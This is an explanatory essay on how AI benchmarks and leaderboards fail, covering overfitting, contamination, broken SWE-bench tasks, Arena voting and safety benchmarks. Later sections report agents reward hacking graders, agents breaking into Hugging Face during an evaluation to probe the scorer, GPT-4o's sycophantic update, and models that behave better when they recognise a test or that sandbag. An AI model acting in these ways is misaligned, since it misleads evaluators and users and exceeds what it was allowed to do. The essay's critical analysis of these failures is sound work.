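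For those experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the step automatically. A new submission must beat the previous best by about one standard error, calculated from the questions on which the two submissions differ. They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs. The ranking barely changed. Sixth and eighth places swapped in the final top ten, and Blum and Hardt found no statistically significant difference between the two leaderboards. The contest had little overfitting, so the result shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest.

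The Ladder also needs more test data when competitors hold several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so somebody with ten accounts forces the organiser to collect ten times as much. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a related method for data analysis in general, in which analysts can use the training data freely but a program controls what they learn about the test data. The usual alternative is to commit to the whole analysis beforehand, which Google Research considers too restrictive for most modern work.

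### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests show how much overfitting happens when people are trying to win rather than to break the system. Until a contest ends, contestants see their scores on only the public part of the test set. Kaggle then ranks them on the private part. If they have overfitted, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

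Kaggle had scored 34 of these contests by accuracy. In all but five, the average gap between public and private scores was within about 2 points, and the public scores were too low about as often as they were too high, whereas overfitting would have made them too high. The five exceptions had other problems. In one, the public and private parts came from different kinds of data. In three others, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 examples, and the last had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

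Roelofs and colleagues looked at the top 10% of submissions separately because overfitting would matter most there. In a contest for the insurer Allstate, which had 24,532 submissions, the leaders' public scores were too high by about 1 point. Under a stricter statistical test, most of the large contests had more gaps than chance would produce, particularly near the top. But with a test set of 200,000 examples, a gap can be statistically significant and still too small to matter.

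Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. Their data aren't enough to settle this, because Kaggle already limited how often contestants could submit, and contestants knew that the private part of the test set would decide the prize. Overfitting was mild under those rules, but researchers who publish results on CIFAR-10 have no submission limit and no final evaluation on private data.

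### A second ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, created something like a final round for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they downloaded pictures from the photo site Flickr that people had uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of models on 10,000 of the new pictures. These are some of the results, with one guess per picture:

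| Model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (before deep learning) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, while the order of the models hardly changed. A fall that large looks like proof of overfitting. But the newest models had years of test scores behind them, so they should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the others. For ImageNet, the relationship was close to

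new accuracy = 1.11 · original accuracy − 20.2

so a lead of 10 points on the old pictures became a lead of about 11 on the new ones. Fisher vectors, a method from before the neural networks, lost as much as the winners did.

Chance can't explain the fall either, since with 10,000 pictures it would rarely move a score by more than a point. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder, even though they took care to match the old ones. When they kept only the easiest of the pictures they had collected, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

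This also matters for claims that models have reached human level. With five guesses per picture, the best model's error rate rose from about 4% on the original pictures to about 10% on the new ones. Karpathy's 5.1% error was measured on the original pictures, so it would be no use for judging models on the new ones unless he labelled those too.

The table supports Hardt's conclusion, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that rankings replicate but absolute scores do not, though rankings are less reliable when models score close together. The original order was reliable for choosing between ResNet-152 and AlexNet, but of very little use for choosing between PNASNet and NASNet-A, which were 0.4 points apart.

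### Training data nobody can inspect

The CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set were public, including the answers, but the convention was not to train on them. Developers train large language models on text from the internet, where researchers also publish their benchmarks, so the training data may contain test questions or answers. This is called contamination, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to find out whether it has happened.

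Unlike an easier or harder set of pictures, contamination can change the order of the models. Suppose model A could solve 70% of a benchmark's problems unaided and model B could solve 68%. If B has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the problems, its expected score is

68 + 0.1 · 32 = 71.2

and it ranks first. The same thing can happen without any copied answers if one developer happens to have trained on more material of the kind that the test uses. Hardt compares this with a weaker student who has crammed harder for the exam.

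Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, try to correct for models' unequal preparation for benchmarks. They point out that current benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways even when they aim to test similar skills. When they give each model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it, the rankings agree much better. This suggests that unequal preparation causes a good part of the disagreement, and that the stability of the ImageNet years could partly return. However, this method measures how good a model could become with further training, and most customers use a model as it comes. For them, a developer's extra preparation is a real advantage, provided that it improves more than the test score.

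### SWE-bench Verified

Researchers have documented contamination and bad grading most thoroughly in SWE-bench. Each problem is a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer then fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should now pass, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets the point only if all the tests pass.

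The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many problems with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Companies then routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

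OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, or 27.6%. OpenAI chose these because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5 |
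| Tests check for extra features that the description leaves out | 18.8 |
| Other | 5.1 |

In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail.

The 59% applies only to the problems reviewed, though news reports could easily apply it to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The reviewers didn't look at the 362 problems outside their sample. Fewer of those probably have tests that reject correct work, since o3 could solve them. But tests that accept incorrect work could still be common there, because a sample of problems that a model often fails mainly helps to find tests that reject correct work.

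If the 82 problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the release notes for a later version of the software.

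OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording for some of them. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen. It doesn't estimate how much contamination raised each company's score, so nobody can use the audit to correct the old ranking. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

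### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew this recommendation within the year, after auditing SWE-bench Pro too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time OpenAI screened every task. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and that these were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task, which gave 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

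Given these figures, the top score of 80.3%, or 587 tasks passed, is rather strange. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, at least 105 did. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, but the engineers named this as the main flaw in only 9.4% of the tasks, about 69. In the remaining cases, the model must have passed despite unfair tests or a misleading prompt. It may have guessed well or seen the original fix.

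Faulty questions are easier to correct for when a model is sure to fail them. When Epoch AI combines benchmarks, it adjusts for the errors in the original FrontierMath, which affected 40% of the problems in Tier 4. It rescales the old scores so that the highest score a model could properly reach counts as 100%, which turns a score of 30% on the original Tier 4 into 50%. This is sensible for difficult mathematics, because a model that solves a problem correctly is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the official one. The same correction would not work for SWE-bench Pro, where it would turn a score of 80.3% into 115%.

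OpenAI expects such audits to get easier, because AI agents can now read through tests and failed attempts that would take people months. Its own two reviews give some reason for caution, because the agents were more lenient than the engineers, especially towards tests that let bad work pass.

### The same model with a different set-up

A score also depends on choices unrelated to the model's training. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides them into two groups. The first covers how the evaluator runs the test, such as the wording of the instructions and the scoring method. The second covers how the evaluator gets access to the model, such as which company's servers they use. Bugs can also occur at each stage. Epoch AI concludes that it is hard to compare any two scores.

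The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI rates two of these choices, the model's provider and the scaffold, as having a high impact. The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and feeds it the results. Even for GPQA, an established multiple-choice test, the standard testing programs differ in their instructions and in how much randomness they allow in the model's answers. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme example of how much the scaffold can matter.

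When an agent has to run programs, its score also depends on the computer. Anthropic tested this with six different limits on memory and processing power on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Under a strict limit, a brief jump in memory use can shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The official leaderboard enforces its limits more leniently, so a developer who enforces them strictly could get a lower score with the same model.

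Companies could choose whichever set-up gives their model the best score, as Google arguably did when it let Gemini Ultra work through each MMLU question 32 times. But when Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores from its own standardised runs, most agreed closely, and it concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. However, GPQA is fairly simple to run, and tests of agents leave much more room for scores to differ. Rerunning a test also can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it in both runs.

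### High scores without doing the task

Agents can also raise their scores without accomplishing the task the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that agents could get high scores on eight benchmarks without doing the work. Their study shows how weak the graders were, but not that the top-ranked models had exploited this weakness.

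In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Counting those attempts as failures may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

The protections against overfitting don't help with this. The Ladder limits what competitors can learn from their scores, and a private test set hides the answers, but both depend on the grader correctly checking whether the work is done. An agent may also go outside the test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

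## Rankings by user vote and the reward for pleasing answers

A ranking by users' votes has no fixed questions to memorise and no grading program to exploit. The best known is Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

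### Two answers and one vote

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a rating R and assumes that

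P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program then finds the ratings that fit the recorded votes best. On this scale, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. For a lead of 50 points, the formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.57

so the higher-ranked model wins about 57% of pairings that have a winner, and users prefer the lower-ranked one in the other 43%.

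The formula can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. But the formula assigns each model a single strength for all questions. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers by GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 to 30 questions on each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. Those figures correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points, so an overall rating depends heavily on what visitors ask.

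### Why voting looked like a cure

Chiang and colleagues presented Arena as an answer to the weaknesses of fixed tests. Contamination is less of a problem when visitors keep writing new questions. Arena can also test models on the many ordinary requests that have no official answer, such as for a poem or a travel plan. Voters don't need to agree on a marking scheme, because they only have to say which of two answers they prefer.

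To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues gave a sample of 160 comparisons to Berkeley graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each and checked the facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters in 73 to 83% of cases and with each other in 79 to 90%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The voters still picked the stronger model most of the time, though by a smaller margin than the students did.

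Voters respond to more than a pleasing style. In a preliminary analysis of Arena's data, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that the quality users perceive is strongly associated with a model's benchmark results. Users' tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone and wordiness.

Comparisons are also more stable than judgments of a single answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For 14 pairs that users judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% as users became harder to please. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

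### What voters cannot check

Someone who asks about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer. They can tell whether a reply is clear and seems complete, but a confident mistake may look as good to them as the truth. In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, experts agreed with users on 68% of 100 comparisons, leaving out ties. Random choices would have given 50% agreement.

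In July 2026 Arena published an audit of more than 2 million factual claims from its conversations. AI search agents estimated how likely each claim was to be true, and Arena adjusted these estimates using a set of verified claims. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of claims were true and an average answer contained five. If errors were independent, all five would be true about 50% of the time (0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share of error-free answers should be higher, but a voter who doesn't check will still miss many errors.

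Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factual accuracy and votes and called the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more. Visitors can now choose a ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25%, though it isn't the default. Votes still count in this ranking, so a model can't reach the top just by avoiding factual claims.

Safety is harder to judge from a vote, because a person who wants dangerous instructions may prefer the model that provides them. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. Users also vote too early to judge long-term benefit. Conversations in the study averaged only 1.3 turns, so someone who asked for advice about a quarrel with their sister would normally have voted before talking to her.

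### Length, formatting and tone

Answers can also win votes by their appearance. Arena's organisers, then a research group called LMSYS, measured this effect in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ · z

Here β is a model's strength, z contains the differences in style between the two answers, and γ is how much those differences affect votes. For length, z is a rescaled version of

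(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a small one. The program estimates β and γ together, and the corrected ranking uses only β.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. With two equally strong models, one unit of extra length on the rescaled measure raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The correction moved some models a long way:

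| Model | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

(Several models can share a rank.)

The correction may also remove credit for real quality. When a model explains its reasoning, the answer becomes longer and often more useful, and the formula can't separate the effects of length and usefulness on the vote. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller voting experiment, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. But correcting for style didn't raise the correlation between the ratings of its ten main models and their benchmark progress, which was 0.73 before the correction and 0.72 after. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the corrected ranking was Arena's default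 view by late October 2026.

Tone seems to matter less than length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. These figures don't measure flattery, because an answer can be cheerful and still contradict the user.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies can also use the votes to prepare for the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on Arena and published only the score of the one they chose. It identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

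How much this helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since more variants should bring a larger gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

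A rough calculation supports LMArena on the question of luck. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical variants would be rated about 14 points too high. Gains of 50 or 100 points require real differences in how much voters like the variants, and new votes won't remove that kind of advantage. LMArena sees nothing wrong with this, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But "best" here means the model voters like most, and a laboratory that enters only one model has no variants to choose from.

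Singh and colleagues also tried it themselves. They submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Access to the questions and votes was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Models whose developers also publish more about how they made them received another 8.9%. These two shares for open models add up to 38.6%, close to the 40.9% that LMArena reported in response. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This also gives the developers of those models more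 data for their next versions.

To find out what such data are worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Arena data in training (%) | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
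| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses fixed questions and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have risen on Arena. ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation may weaken for models trained specifically on this kind of question. Some questions on Arena also repeat. Of those Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

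Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that submits models to Arena, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. Arena sells private evaluations to AI companies, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Arena says that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. But it promised to state this explicitly in future rules, which suggests that the old ones were not very clear. It also said it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

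### Meta's Llama 4 submission

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, but Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, users were confused because they found Maverick worse than some models ranked below it.

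In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, the platform said that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised for human preference, and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as the platform expected. The platform published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version of Maverick to the site, and changed its rules. The case shows that a large company thought it worthwhile to make a special version for the voters, and that people who chose Maverick for its rank got a different model from the one that had been ranked.

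### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

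OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

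Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins:

0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.74 (frank)

0.8 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.66 (flattering)

With 60% of the weight on the main signal, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Training now favours the flattering answer, although each signal still scores both answers as before.

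OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let such concerns block a release. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

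This is good evidence that users' approval can fail to reveal sycophancy, because OpenAI already had the approval data when it made its decision. It is weaker evidence that training on approval caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data, and doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment.

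### From approval to leaderboards

OpenAI's account doesn't mention Arena or any other leaderboard, so the role of leaderboards in sycophancy is an inference. One argument for it is that Arena votes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings both record what a person likes at the moment of reading. OpenAI's trials with users also used side-by-side preferences, which is essentially Arena's method, and they didn't reveal the sycophancy.

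Many developers also use similar comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then use its predictions to score new answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that Arena and reward models both use the Bradley–Terry model, though it describes the use in reward models as less straightforward. A company that wants to climb a voting leaderboard therefore already has the tools to train its models to win votes.

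But Arena differs from ChatGPT in ways that could reduce the reward for flattery. Voters see a rival answer next to the flattering one, which may make the flattery easier to notice. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers trying out models, who may need less reassurance than someone asking about their marriage. The small effect of a positive tone on votes doesn't settle whether Arena rewards flattery, because it doesn't show whether the winning answers agreed with the user.

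A direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without Arena's votes, then count how often each copy endorses a user's false statement. The training experiment by Singh and colleagues came close to this design, but it measured win rates and exam scores, not sycophancy.

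## Alignment and safety as benchmark targets

Some critics claim that competition for scores has led the field to neglect alignment. Researchers have tried to check such claims by counting papers and published test results. Most of these counts cover "AI safety", a broader term that also includes work on misuse and catastrophic risks.

### Counting safety papers

For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro classified 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to label each paper's main subject as safety, ethics, reliability or something else, based on its title and abstract. They defined safety as research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. In a second round, they dropped papers that treated safety as a side issue.

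The online post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes a similar count for three of these conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The two counts put the share of safety papers, in per cent, at:

| Year | Ten conferences | Three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 0.3 |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | – | 8.3 |

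The two counts are less independent than they look, because they share many papers and both used a language model from DeepSeek. Silva also had a model from a different family repeat part of the work. The two models agreed closely on which papers to keep in the first round (kappa 0.89), but much less closely on whether safety was central enough to count (0.46).

The result also depends on what counts as safety. Silva found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers, 2,182 compared with 4,226. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted a different collection by keywords and found almost equal numbers, 2,874 and 2,959, with another 609 that mixed the two.

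Both conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a great deal of safety research appears. They also don't measure how much money or time goes into safety, or how much would be enough. Still, they show that safety is no longer a tiny subject at these conferences. In Silva's count, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, slightly more than the number on ethics that year. Most of the growth seems to come from researchers without links to known safety organisations or funders. According to the online post, 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had such links, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

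Some safety topics have received little attention. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for 72% of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. Only 14 papers are mainly about models that scheme or deceive, and 11 about testing for dangerous capabilities. About 94% rely on automated metrics and 1% on studies with people, so safety researchers largely share the field's preference for tests that a program can score. Interpretability rarely appears on leaderboards but is the largest topic, with 761 papers, so researchers evidently don't need a public ranking to take up a subject.

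### What developers publish

Developers of leading models report capability results more consistently than safety results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, compares what the developers of seven leading models published. Almost all of them reported the usual capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench Verified. Most results were missing for the nine benchmarks of "responsible AI", which covers qualities such as fairness, security and truthfulness. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a security benchmark.

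Stanford HAI cautions that companies also test and red-team their models internally before release, but rarely report results on shared benchmarks. A company that tests for bias with its own questions therefore gets an empty entry in the comparison, just like a company that doesn't test at all. The empty entries are clearer evidence of a lack of common tests than of a lack of testing. Without common tests, a buyer can compare two models' programming scores but has no such figures for their safety.

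Independent evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena also mostly evaluate reasoning, programming, mathematics and work with images, rather than fairness or safety. Stanford HAI says this is partly because a measure of fairness that suits a hiring program may not suit a medical one. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests are easier to apply across different uses, but developers differ in whether and how they report the results.

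### Why alignment is hard to rank

Researchers have to agree on whose intentions count before they can rank models by alignment. A user who asks for a persuasive advertisement for a useless supplement wants it to be convincing, but the developer may want it to be honest. A model can't fully satisfy both, so its score depends on whose intentions the benchmark's makers favour. Benchmark makers often leave such questions open. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none.

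People also disagree about what safety includes. Leading companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers would make them restrict a model. According to Silva, these mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and few besides NVIDIA's and Cohere's would require a company to act because its model discriminates. Silva and Oduro argue that this focus leaves out harm to Black people in particular, and found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Their definition of safety makes a low number likely since, as they acknowledge, it usually counts research on social bias as ethics. But a safety leaderboard that used the same definition would leave out fairness too.

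A single combined score would raise another problem, because improving one quality can make others worse. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner on models that analyse faces. Adding noise during training better protected the privacy of the people in the data, but made the models less fair, less explainable and less accurate. None of the methods they tried improved fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness together. The winner of a combined ranking would therefore depend on how much weight the ranking's makers gave each quality.

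Averages also work badly when the failures that matter are rare and severe. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files without permission once in every 10,000 tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, it has a 95% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of making no such mistake and getting a perfect score. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it will delete files about 100 times a day. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit p, testers need n tasks without a single failure, where

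(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

Checking a limit of one failure per 10,000 tasks requires about 30,000 test tasks. Even then, a rude reply and a deleted database count equally in the average unless someone decides how much worse the deletion is.

The last difficulty hardly arises with tests of knowledge. A model can't solve an equation just because it recognises that it is taking an exam, but it may behave better when it recognises a test of its behaviour. Suppose model A breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks but never in tasks that it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of them. Its measured rate is

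0.2 · 5% = 1%

Model B breaks the rule in 2% of all tasks, whether or not they are tests. The ranking puts Model A first, although A is more than twice as likely as B to break the rule in use. In tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score looks safer, a model can instead score below its true ability. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues mention research showing that developers can program models to underperform on benchmarks, a practice called sandbagging.

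### The argument for safety benchmarks

Despite these obstacles, some safety researchers want more benchmarks rather than fewer, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also worked on MMLU. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, argues that a benchmark starts an unspoken competition because it lets people call one model better than another, and so it influences where researchers put their effort and funders their money. If researchers can score knowledge and reasoning but not honesty, they will mostly compete on those. A good test of honesty would give them a reason to compete on that as well.

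Hendrycks and his colleagues reason much as critics of leaderboards do, but they want to use the effect for safety. Many researchers have already built safety tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the relevant safety datasets dated from 2023, with up to 15 more in the first two months of 2024. The survey shows that the number of benchmarks is growing, but not that they have made any model safer.

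Making safety a benchmark target depends on having tests that developers can't score well on just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress in capabilities as progress on safety. A company may do this to look responsible, and a researcher may do it to win a grant. Ren and colleagues also think that people accept some ordinary research as safety research because a well-known safety team produced it.

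### How *Safetywashing* tested the tests

To find out which safety benchmarks were open to this, Ren and colleagues first needed a single measure of general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and sets of mathematics and common-sense questions, and put all 12 on the same scale:

z = (score − average of all models) / standard deviation

A model's capability score is a weighted sum of these values:

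capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Benchmarks whose scores correlate more strongly with the others get more weight. The combined score accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest, scored 4.58, and a very small version of Qwen 1.5 scored −7.56. If all 12 benchmarks had equal weight, a model scoring 4.58 would be about 1.3 standard deviations above average on each.

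They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that second and third place are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. A value of 100% means identical rankings, 0% no relationship and −100% opposite rankings. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Their results included:

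| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models on long texts | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2 |
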